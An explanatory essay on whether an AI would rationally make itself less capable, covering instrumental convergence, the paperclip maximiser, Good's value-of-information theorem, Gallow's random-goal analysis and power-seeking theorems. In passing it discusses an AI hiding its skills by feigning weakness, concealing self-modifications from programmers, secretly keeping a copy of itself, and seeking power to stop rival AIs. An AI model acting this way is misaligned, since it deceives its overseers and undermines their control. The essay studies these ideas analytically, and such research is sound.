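# Would a Capable AI Make Itself Less Capable? Instrumental Reasons For and Against Self-Limitation

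## What counts as an AI making itself less capable?

An agent limits itself when it deliberately gives up some capability, expecting this to help it reach its goals. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. A program might limit itself by deleting some of its knowledge, slowing its own reasoning, or handing its work to a less able replacement. Theorists of advanced AI have mostly studied the tendency to gain capability, since greater capability helps with almost any goal. Several quite different things look like an AI making itself weaker, so we need to know which of them count before we ask whether the same reasoning could ever favour weakness.

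The usual example in these discussions is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in a wiki on AI safety, defines the machine's utility as the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the machine takes the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. The paperclips stand for any goal that misses what humans care about. The example is useful here because the machine places no value on its own intelligence.

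Suppose the maximiser is about to hand over to a successor and can choose a design that is smarter than itself, equally smart, or less smart. It wants only paperclips, so it cannot prefer the smarter design for its intelligence alone.

### Goals, means and expected utility

The maximiser's *final goal* is to make paperclips, meaning that it values them for their own sake. It values steel and electricity only as means to that goal, so it has *instrumental reasons* to get them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and "means-ends reasoning in general". For the maximiser, a more intelligent successor is therefore another means of making paperclips, like a bigger furnace.

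Means rarely work for certain, so the machine has to weigh chances. Decision theorists do this by calculating an act's *expected utility*. They assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability given the act, and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. For her, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

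The maximiser can rank its three designs in the same way, by expected paperclips, giving no weight to intelligence itself. In an invented example, the smarter design has an even chance of making 100 million paperclips or 20 million, the equal makes 50 million for certain, and the duller one makes 30 million for certain. The smarter design has the highest expected output, 60 million, so the machine builds it. If the chance of making 100 million were only 30 per cent, the smarter design's expected output would fall to 44 million, and the machine would build its equal instead. If the duller design would lead to 70 million paperclips, the machine would build that one.

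### The decision rule

Written out, the agent chooses the change

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m} \sum_{o} P(o \mid m)\, U_{\text{now}}(o)$$

Here $m$ is any change the agent could make, including no change, and $o$ is any possible outcome. $P(o \mid m)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $o$ if it makes change $m$. $U_{\text{now}}$ is the utility function the agent has *when it chooses*, which assigns a value to each outcome.

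Whether an AI would choose to change its own utility function depends on which utility function it uses to score the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum, 1, whatever happens on the board. This is the best move available if the program scores the future by the function it will have afterwards. But if it uses its current function, which rewards winning, the rewrite is a mistake, because its later self would have no reason to play well. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* applies the same reasoning to Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because his current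 values oppose the murders that would follow.

$P(o \mid m)$ needs equal care, because after the change a different decision-maker will be in charge, and the agent has to predict what that decision-maker will do. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action consists of something the agent does to the world and a choice of the policy that will run from the next step on. A policy is a complete rule for turning past experience into the next action. They call an agent *realistic* if it values the future by its current utility function and predicts its behaviour from the policy it will actually have. They prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will move only to policies that continue to choose optimally by its original utility function.

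That model lets the agent make any modification at any time, but it assumes that what the agent observes cannot depend on the modification itself. Others can therefore react to the agent's new behaviour, but not to its changed internals. The rule above has no such restriction. If rivals would relax on learning that a machine had become less capable, $P(o \mid m)$ includes that effect.

### Rewriting oneself or building a replacement

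A program can edit itself, as the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) does when it works on its own full Python codebase without a separate program to do the editing. It can also write a new program, start it, and switch itself off. Under the rule, these two options pose the same choice, though they seem very different to a human, who has only one body. Each is a change $m$ that leads to a world in which some decision-maker is at work, and for the maximiser, $U_{\text{now}}$ depends only on the paperclips, whoever makes them.

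*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, also finds "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares the agent's goals and keeping the agent's own goals the same over time. To such an agent, its future self is just another part of the environment. The field's vocabulary also covers both cases with one term. In *Reflective stability*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given a choice of how to construct a successor or modify its own code, it would build only successors that think similarly in that regard.

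This equivalence matters in practice. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considered a machine designed with a revulsion against editing its own code, and noted that it might build proxy agents to do the computations it could not do itself. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* lists other workarounds, including a robot that operates an outside programming console. A machine trying to become weaker could use the same workarounds.

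Still, building a weaker replacement is not quite the same as editing oneself to be weaker. An agent that writes its replacement from scratch has to get its goal into the new program, a problem that *Embedded Agency* calls value loading. An agent that edits itself faces this problem less directly. An agent whose final goal mentions itself, such as a wish that *it* should go on existing, can also value the two options differently. Building a weaker program also only counts as self-limitation if the old agent stops running. A maximiser that builds a simple helper to sort wire, but keeps running the factory itself, has added a tool without becoming less capable.

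### Less capable at what?

An agent's capability must be measured independently of its actual circumstances, by how well it can achieve goals across a range of situations. This depends on what it knows, how well and how fast it reasons, and which actions it can take. One design is more capable than another if it does better on the same assortment of tasks. The less capable design may still make more paperclips in the situation the agent actually faces. If "capable" instead meant "likely to achieve its goal, all things considered", no agent that followed the rule could ever choose to be less capable, because the rule selects whatever best serves the agent's present goal.

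Self-limitation is giving up capability in this sense, or choosing a successor that has less of it, as a means to a goal.

The words "as a means to a goal" exclude accidents. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The rover has changed its own future policy for the worse, but the change was not a means to any of its goals. An *ignorant* agent, in their terminology, is especially prone to this because it predicts the future as though its present policy will always be the one running. It therefore gives the same score to two plans that differ only in what they do to its code. Since it is indifferent between leaving its circuitry alone and wrecking it, it may well end up weaker without having had a reason to weaken itself.

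An AI that declines to improve does not make itself less capable, because its capability stays the same. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and so be indifferent to it. Such indifference is not self-limitation. He also allows that an agent might prefer less intelligence if intelligence has drawbacks, and an agent that acts on that preference does limit itself. The baseline is the agent's current capability, not the most capable version it could have become. A maximiser that builds its equal when a smarter design is available has turned down an upgrade, but it limits itself only if it builds a successor less capable than itself.

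An AI that has lost a skill and an AI that is hiding one can produce identical test results. The difference is whether the AI could still use the skill if it tried. Feigning weakness keeps the skill available for later, so an AI that wants to look weak often gives up less by pretending. Arbital notes that an AI that understood its programmers might also conceal its self-modifications from them, so poor performance alone is little evidence that an AI has become less capable.

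The chess program that set its utility to 1 would also disappoint an observer, because it would stop playing good chess. But it would keep its knowledge of openings and its ability to search ahead, and restoring the old utility function would make it play as before. The program has changed its final goal without becoming less capable. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, is the general reason to treat changes in goals and changes in intelligence separately. He describes circumstances in which an agent would have reason to change its final goal, which it can do without becoming less intelligent. For instance, potential partners may be able to inspect the agent and be willing to deal with it only if it values keeping its commitments.

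Giving up a single action is harder to classify. The maximiser might give a rival the only key to a warehouse, to guarantee that it will never raid the stock. This lowers its capability, since the definition includes available actions, but only slightly, because it reasons as well as ever and performs as before in nearly every other situation. Giving up an action differs from losing intelligence, and an argument for one is rarely an argument for the other. The distinction is less clear when nearly everything an agent does depends on the action, as it might with network access.

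### Breadth and permanence

A loss of capability can be narrow or general. An agent that forgets how to play chess does worse only where chess matters, while one that halves its working memory does somewhat worse at almost everything. Whether a loss is reversible depends as much on who has the means to reverse it as on what the agent has destroyed.

General losses of capability tend to be harder to undo, because repair takes skill. Arbital notes that less advanced agents might not understand which self-modifications or successors lead to which outcomes, and that safe self-modification may require quite a high level of skill. An agent that reduced its own capability far enough could fall below that level. It would then be unable to rebuild what it had lost, even if it still had all the tools and good reason to use them.

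A maximiser might delete its ability to play chess to make room for data about furnaces. This is the mildest kind of self-limitation: deliberate, narrow, and reversible as long as the machine can relearn chess. If the deletion gained nothing, the rule would leave the machine indifferent. The self-modifying agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) changes itself only if doing so strictly increases value, so it would keep its chess ability. Rewriting the chess code to produce the same moves in half the time would not be self-limitation, because the maximiser would give up nothing.

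An AI might erase most of its reasoning power in front of witnesses after secretly storing a full copy of itself on a server. This would not require exotic technology, since software agents can easily make exact duplicates, as Bostrom remarks. If the AI can start the copy whenever it likes, it has only hidden its capability and is feigning weakness. If only a timer can start the copy, a year later, the loss is real but temporary. If the witnesses find the server and wipe it, the loss may be permanent, even though the AI never chose a permanent loss.

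The maximiser might instead replace itself with a thousand small copies, none of which can design a furnace alone. Each copy is weaker than the original, but whether the successor is weaker depends on what counts as the successor. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it may be better to identify such agents by their final values than by their bodies, memories or abilities. By that standard, the thousand copies count as one successor and are tested together. If they work together well enough to outperform the original, the maximiser has not limited itself.

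An agent that deletes the tools it uses to edit its own code is the hardest case to classify. It still performs as well as before at everything except improving itself. This goes further than declining an upgrade, because an agent that merely declines can change its mind. The agent has given up only one action, but the abilities of all its later versions depend on that action, so over a long future the loss could be far larger than the loss of any ordinary skill. This holds only if the agent also can't write a separate, smarter successor; if it can, it has barely limited itself.

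## Why would an agent normally prefer more capability?

The standard argument for self-improvement rests on the fact that when an agent changes its own code, it affects everything it does afterwards. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) considered a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and takes the ones most likely to meet its goals. Such a system can alter its own software or hardware. Some alterations would damage it so badly that it no longer met its goals, but others would make it more effective for the whole of its future. Omohundro therefore expected almost all AIs to seek and make improvements to themselves. He also expected them to study their own workings closely, since a system with a poor model of itself can't tell a good alteration from a harmful one.

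Small changes in output add up when an agent expects to run for a long time. Suppose the paperclip maximiser makes a million paperclips a day and expects to run for 10,000 days. If a code revision halts production for one day and then raises output by 1 per cent, the maximiser loses a million paperclips and gains about 100 million. It would still gain overall if the revision halted production for three months. A revision that lowered output by 1 per cent would lose it about 100 million paperclips over the same period, so it would need some larger benefit to accept the change.

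Improvements can also build on each other. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) summarises and then disputes the classic accounts, in which a system that has become somewhat more capable can improve itself again, and so on, possibly until humans cannot control the result.

Omohundro called the tendency to self-improve a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people file their tax returns because failing to do so would cause trouble and get in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

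This difference matters for self-limitation because a machine that desired intelligence for its own sake would have to overcome that desire before making itself less intelligent. The maximiser has no such desire, so it would give up some intelligence as readily as any other resource if that led to more paperclips.

### When extra intelligence is worth most

Bostrom argued that better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He concluded that "many types of intelligent agent" would seek cognitive enhancement, a weaker claim than Omohundro's "almost all AIs". He also held that the usefulness of any particular ability depends on the agent's goals and situation, and he allowed for exceptions where intelligence requires too many resources or where others react badly to it.

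In one special case, though, Bostrom thought a rational agent would place a very high value on becoming smarter. Its goals must be "fairly unbounded", so that it can always do more to serve them, and it must be in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future of life from Earth and all the cosmic resources within reach as it preferred.

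The maximiser's goal is unbounded because another paperclip is always an improvement. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* supposes that an unopposed superintelligence could make $10^{55}$ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. If an upgrade raised the maximiser's chance of doing this by only one in a billion, it would add $10^{46}$ expected paperclips, far more than any benefit a weaker design could bring to an ordinary factory.

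If either feature is missing, the value of the upgrade drops sharply. A machine that only wants to keep one warehouse stocked has little use for other galaxies. Bostrom also notes that if a machine becomes superintelligent late, its competitors may already have secured the resources it would have colonised. We therefore can't infer from this special case how strongly an ordinary agent would want to be smarter. Theorists also disagree about how many goals favour capability at all.

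### Having more options

The reasoning so far is based on what capability tends to do. Simple mathematics gives a firmer result, though for an idealised agent.

Let $W$ be the set of plans that a weaker agent could carry out and $S$ the set that a stronger agent could carry out. Let $EU(a)$ be the expected utility of plan $a$, scored by the goal the agent has now. If every plan in $W$ is also in $S$, then

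$$\max_{a \in S} EU(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in W} EU(a)$$

The stronger agent's best plan is at least as good as the weaker agent's, because the stronger agent can carry out the weaker agent's plan and leave its extra options unused.

For example, suppose a weaker maximiser can buy wire from one of two suppliers, and would make 40 million paperclips with the first supplier's wire or 50 million with the second's. A stronger maximiser can also run its own wire mill. If the mill would lead to 45 million paperclips, the stronger maximiser buys from the second supplier and makes 50 million, as the weaker one would. If the mill would lead to 65 million, the stronger maximiser uses it and makes 15 million more than the weaker one. The extra option doesn't leave it worse off in either case.

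*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this idea with a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. The agent chooses the feasible sequence of actions that leads to the final state it values most. Since resources only add to the available actions, Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that they are "never detrimental". Resources have positive value when the best strategy the agent could hope to use includes an action that requires them.

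If resources are defined broadly enough to include technology, a skill can reasonably be counted as a resource too. A machine that can design furnaces has every plan available to an otherwise identical machine that can't, plus the plans that involve designing a furnace.

The inequality is guaranteed only if $S$ contains every plan in $W$, where a plan is a complete course of action *with all its effects*. Suppose the second wire supplier refuses to deal with any machine that could run its own mill. The stronger maximiser can still place an order, but it won't get the wire. The weaker machine's best plan is then missing from $S$, so the proof does not apply.

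The inequality also compares the best plans available to the two agents, which may differ from the plans they choose. A chess player with an extra queen has more legal moves but could still pick a terrible one. To conclude that the stronger agent will do better, we have to assume that it finds its best plan and sticks to it.

### Why free information can't hurt

Knowledge is harder to leave unused than a wire mill, because an agent can't easily act as though it had never learned a fact. We therefore need a separate argument that an agent should expect to do at least as well by knowing more.

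In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof about an agent that can either choose an act now or make an observation first. He showed that observing first never has lower expected utility than choosing at once, provided that making the observation does not itself reduce utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history.

Suppose the maximiser must choose between a safe act that yields 50 for certain and a risky act that yields 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If it chooses at once, the risky act has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the maximiser takes the safe act and gets 50.

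Now suppose a free test would reveal whether the risky act will succeed. With probability 0.4 the test is positive, and the maximiser takes the risky act and gets 100. With probability 0.6 it is negative, and the maximiser takes the safe act and gets 50. The expected value of testing first is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, which is 20 more than without the test.

The general result has the same form. Write $E_k$ for the possible results of the observation and $A_j$ for the available acts. Then

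$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

The left side is the expected utility of an agent that sees the result before choosing the best act for it, and the right side is that of an agent that must choose one act to cover every possible result. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the left side as an average of maxima and the right side as the maximum of an average. The informed agent can always match the uninformed one by ignoring the result and taking the act it would have chosen without it. It does better whenever some result would lead it to a better act.

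An observation is worth nothing to a maximiser if no result would change its choice. For example, if the risky act yielded 60 when it failed, instead of 0, it would beat the safe act whatever the test result, so the maximiser would gain nothing by testing.

The result is older than Good's paper. Torsell traces versions of it to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson on repeated bets, and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

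Ayer had asked about the evidence people already have, which Good's proof about new observations didn't directly address. Good replied that we can treat existing evidence as a record and consulting it as one more observation, which is worth making if it takes practically no resources. His reply also covers an agent deciding whether to delete some of its memories. If keeping and consulting them takes no resources, the agent can't expect to gain by deleting them.

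Good's proof is less informative about reasoning power. It assumes an agent that already holds coherent probabilities and updates them correctly, so it doesn't model what happens when an agent thinks harder about the evidence it has. The case for wanting more speed and skill in reasoning has to rest on the argument from a larger set of options.

Schwarz also points out that Good's proof tacitly assumes that learning the answer doesn't affect how well each act would turn out, and that the agent will later update correctly and choose the act with the highest expected utility. He argues, using counterexamples, that the conclusion can fail even if these assumptions hold.

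### What a weaker agent gives up

An agent that turns down an upgrade can usually accept it later. An agent that makes itself weaker takes on further losses.

An agent that gives up a skill loses options it might need one day. A paperclip maximiser may know how to make wire from scrap metal but not need to, because steel is cheap. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a steel shortage, and the skill would save a million paperclips in one, the skill has an expected value of 10,000 paperclips today, even though the maximiser will almost certainly never use it. An agent that judged its skills only by how often it used them would therefore discard too many.

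Some of these losses are permanent. Omohundro argued that self-improvement is valuable because its effects last, but the effects of a harmful change last too. Suppose the maximiser will make 50 million paperclips if it stays as it is. It knows it could switch permanently to a weaker design with a 60 per cent chance of making 80 million and a 40 per cent chance of making 10 million. The weaker design has an expected output of 52 million, so the maximiser seems to have a reason to weaken itself.

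But suppose it will learn within a month how the weaker design would perform. If it waits, it can switch if the design would do better and stay as it is otherwise. Its expected output is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 million. The maximiser should wait unless the delay would reduce its expected output by more than 16 million paperclips. If it could reverse the change freely, it would have no such reason to wait, because it could try the weaker design and go back if the design did badly. So an agent with good evidence in favour of weakening itself may still do better to wait, since it can make the change later but might not be able to undo it.

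A weaker agent is also easier for rivals to exploit. In his talk on the drives, Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving her position. Other people can exploit faults like this by offering her a series of trades that she will accept individually but that together are certain to lose her money. Omohundro thought that competitors push an agent to fix only the faults they are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for every exploitable fault and remove it if the repair took few enough resources. An AI that had weakened its own reasoning would be worse at finding such faults.

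Bostrom disagreed about how much this matters. He saw no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, because an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having some. How much an agent could lose therefore depends on who else is around and what they could take.

An agent with ambitious goals could lose a great deal by making itself less capable. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would want to stop humans from building others like it, since a competitor might force it to divide the universe's resources or even destroy it. An agent that made itself weaker would make both outcomes more likely.

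An agent's reasons to want more capability also depend on what other agents want. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control. A paperclip maximiser loses nothing by giving way to a stronger machine that also cares only about paperclips. Giving way is not self-limitation here, because the stronger machine carries on its work as its successor.

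### Five conditions

The case for preferring a stronger successor to a weaker one depends on five conditions:

1. Capability is free. The agent pays nothing to gain it, keep it or use it.
2. Nobody acts differently because of the agent's capability.
3. The agent's later self carries out the plan that the agent now judges best.
4. The successor keeps the agent's present goal.
5. The goal is indifferent to the agent's own capability.

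Suppose all five hold, and take the best plan that a weaker successor could carry out. A stronger successor could carry out the same plan. Its extra capability uses no additional resources and nobody reacts to it, so the plan leads to the same outcome. The present agent gives this outcome the same score in both cases, because its goal doesn't depend on how capable the successor is. The stronger successor still has that goal and will carry out the plan the present agent judges best, so the present agent should expect it to do at least as well as the weaker one.

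Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model satisfies all five conditions by construction. Any resources that the agent doesn't assign to a region carry over to the next step without loss. What happens in a region depends only on its state and the action taken there, so unassigned resources affect nothing. The agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, using a single utility function that scores only the states of the regions. The model therefore shows why capability is valuable when the conditions hold, but not what an agent should do when they don't.

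Real agents may well violate each of these conditions. Intelligence takes time and storage. Bostrom points out that models of the value of information usually assume that agents are "not transparent" to one another, but other agents may be able to see what a machine can do and respond to it. An agent's later self may also abandon a plan that looked best when the agent made it.

Omohundro warned in his talk that a modification that subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, throughout its future. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would want better versions of itself only to the extent that it could keep them aligned with its own preferences. Salib goes further, arguing that improved AIs would threaten the existence of the AIs that made them.

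Some goals concern the agent's own capability. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Bostrom remarked that an intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long.

Self-limitation can be rational only if at least one of the five conditions fails. If all five hold, the agent can't expect to gain by becoming weaker, though it may be indifferent to losing a skill it is certain it will never need.

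If one of the conditions fails, self-limitation becomes possible, but the agent may still do better to stay as it is. The failure might even give the agent a reason to stay capable. For example, rivals who notice that the maximiser is strong might leave its factories alone, which would give it another reason to stay strong. And where capability does have drawbacks, the benefits may outweigh them.

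Even if becoming weaker would be better than doing nothing, the agent should compare it with its other options. Arbital makes the same point about claims that a strategy is useful for most goals. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but it is a poor choice if someone else is selling one for $400.

Suppose the maximiser spends electricity worth 2 million paperclips on storing its knowledge of metallurgy. This gives it some reason to delete the files. If it expects the knowledge to earn it only 1 million paperclips, deleting the files is better than leaving them as they are. But if it could compress them without losing any knowledge, and store them using electricity worth only 100,000 paperclips, it should do that instead, because it would end up 900,000 paperclips ahead.

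## Does that preference hold for most goals?

In arguing for instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that certain things, including greater intelligence, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore try to get them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway.

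Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. His main target is a much stronger claim, that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent could want to be smarter without seeking nearly that much power, so only part of his critique applies to self-improvement.

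Even a harmless upgrade can be a bad idea. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spent improving itself would delay the milk. Some people have replied that upgrades would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right that we can't judge an upgrade's downsides without knowing the agent's goal, but once we know it, we can often estimate them. For the paperclip maximiser, they include the paperclips that don't get made while the factory stands idle.

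The two claims differ less when an agent is deciding whether to give up capability it already has. Gallow's reasons for not seeking a fortune would not be reasons to destroy one he already had. A capable agent has already spent the effort and resources needed to become capable, so giving up capability would save only what it takes to keep and use it. Even if few agents would go to much trouble to become smarter, it doesn't follow that many would make themselves less smart.

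### Choosing a goal at random

Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia. We know nothing about her desires, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't infer anything about them from her intelligence. Gallow therefore draws Sia's desires at random, gives her a decision, and asks how likely she is to choose each act.

The model has a finite list of worlds, which are all the ways things might be as far as Sia can tell. The number $D(W)$ measures how much she desires world $W$. For each act $A$, each world has a probability $P_A(W)$. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility, using $D(W)$ as the utility of each world.

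Gallow's random draw meets three conditions. We expect Sia to like every world equally, on average. For each world, she is as likely to like it a given amount more than average as the same amount less. And if we learn how much she likes some worlds, we can infer nothing about how much she likes the others.

The results also depend on how much detail the worlds include. If they include only the number of paperclips, the world with 50 million paperclips might come about whether or not Sia upgrades herself. Gallow calls this a "small world" decision. In a "grand world" decision, the worlds also include which act she chose, so no world can follow from two different acts, and Sia can care about the act itself. Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right model for real agents. For instance, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to seize more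 hardware.

His central result concerns any two acts in a one-off decision. A random Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first. The difference between their expected utilities is

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = \sum_W \left[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\right] D(W)$$

The weights in square brackets add up to zero, so the average value of a world cancels out. This leaves a sum of independent quantities, each as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum is too. This holds in both small and grand worlds. If Sia's only options were a one-off upgrade and staying as she is, we should therefore give each a 50 per cent chance.

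With more than two acts, Gallow proves a lower bound for grand worlds. An act has to beat every alternative to be chosen. It has a 50 per cent chance of beating each one, and beating some of them never makes it less likely to beat the rest. With $n$ acts, the chance that Sia chooses any particular one is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

If Sia can upgrade herself, stay as she is or weaken herself, the chance that she weakens herself is at least 25 per cent. With a fourth option, it is at least 12.5 per cent. These figures are this high because the model allows her to want anything, including weakness for its own sake. The model doesn't assume that anything about weakness makes it attractive.

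### The bias against leaving things to chance

Gallow does find three biases. The first, which favours acts that leave less to chance, requires a stronger assumption: that Sia's liking for each world comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

This equals 1 for an act certain to lead to one world, and 0.5 for an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. When an act spreads its probability over many worlds, Sia's likes and dislikes tend to average out, so the act is rarely the best or the worst. A more predictable act is more often one or the other, so it is more often the best when there are three or more acts. With only two acts, each is still equally likely to be the better one.

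Gallow writes that, "if anything", cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because Sia won't know what she will choose once she is smarter. Suppose that staying as she is and weakening herself each lead to one known world, while an upgrade could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. On his assumptions, Sia upgrades about 28 per cent of the time and chooses each of the other two options about 36 per cent of the time. The bias is modest, and it needn't always count against enhancement. A weaker Sia might be easier to predict, but she would have less control over what happened to her.

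A more serious problem with applying this result to intelligence is that the calculation treats an upgrade as a single act whose possible results have the same probabilities whatever Sia wants. But an upgrade is useful largely because her later choices depend on what she wants. She will use her added intelligence to make paperclips if she wants paperclips, or to calculate digits of pi if she wants those. To represent this, a model needs at least two steps, one in which Sia gains an ability and another in which she decides how to use it.

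### Keeping choices open

Gallow's other two biases appear in decisions with several steps. He considers two theories of how a rational agent should plan. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and takes those choices as given. A *resolute* agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even if another choice looks better later. An agent that can bind its future self behaves like a resolute one. Gallow shows how the theories differ using a game in which an agent may pay to stay ignorant.

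In another game, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, she must take one of them, and we know nothing about her tastes. She will wait on the first day with a probability of 90%, since the first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite. In general, Gallow finds that both kinds of planner lean towards choices that allow more choices later, though for different reasons and not necessarily to the same degree.

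Sia also leans towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever prize she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets *a* along with the change, which she may like or dislike for its own sake. Only one of these three possible results involves changing her desires. If how much she likes each result is drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. She would have the same bias against an upgrade that might alter her goals.

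The same reasoning applies to giving up capability. Suppose a skill lets Sia bring about any one of three results, and without it she can bring about only two of them. In a grand world decision she compares five cases: three in which she keeps the skill and two in which she gives it up. If her liking for each case comes from the same distribution, her favourite will be one in which she keeps the skill 60 per cent of the time. If the skill raised the number of results from nine to ten, she would keep it only about 53 per cent of the time. The bias therefore favours capability, but only slightly when the capability adds little to what she can already do.

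Gallow warns that having more possible choices is different from ensuring that one will have choices. In his example, Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. A resolute Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to stop at once, because most of her possible plans include at least one round. By the same reasoning, she might lean towards weakening herself if a weaker machine would face more decisions, perhaps because more customers would hire it.

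He also distinguishes being more likely to do something from being likely to do it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't at all likely to pick either.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several mathematical results seem to support a stronger conclusion than Gallow's. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent spreads its resources over separate regions of the universe. Every optimal strategy takes resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if the agent has a plan for taking them that gains at least as much as it uses, and if it could use them elsewhere to do better than it could without them.

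This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, suppose the best result it can achieve elsewhere is worth 100 without a forest's timber and 130 with it. If the state of the forest can add at most 20 to that value, every optimal strategy takes some timber, because 130 is more than 100 + 20.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this for any goal that meets these conditions. They don't draw goals at random, so Gallow's even split doesn't affect the proof. But the result concerns resources. Their agent always finds the best available strategy, so it can't learn to reason better. They acknowledge that the model handles "intelligence enhancement" awkwardly. One workaround they suggest is an agent that can act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, though this would represent a gain in speed rather than judgement.

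Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do count goals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Its goal is a *reward function*, which gives every state a number. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state $s$ as

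$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction keeps the total finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can stay put, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

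In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into a slightly more flexible one, or shut down for good. They take a reward function and swap the rewards of different states. Suppose shutdown is worth 3 and no other state is worth more than 2, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 3 with the reward of a state in the right-hand room, the agent goes right. For every reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements lead the agent to the right-hand room as to the left, and at least as many lead it to either room as to shutdown. The proof works because the options on the right include a relabelled copy of those on the left.

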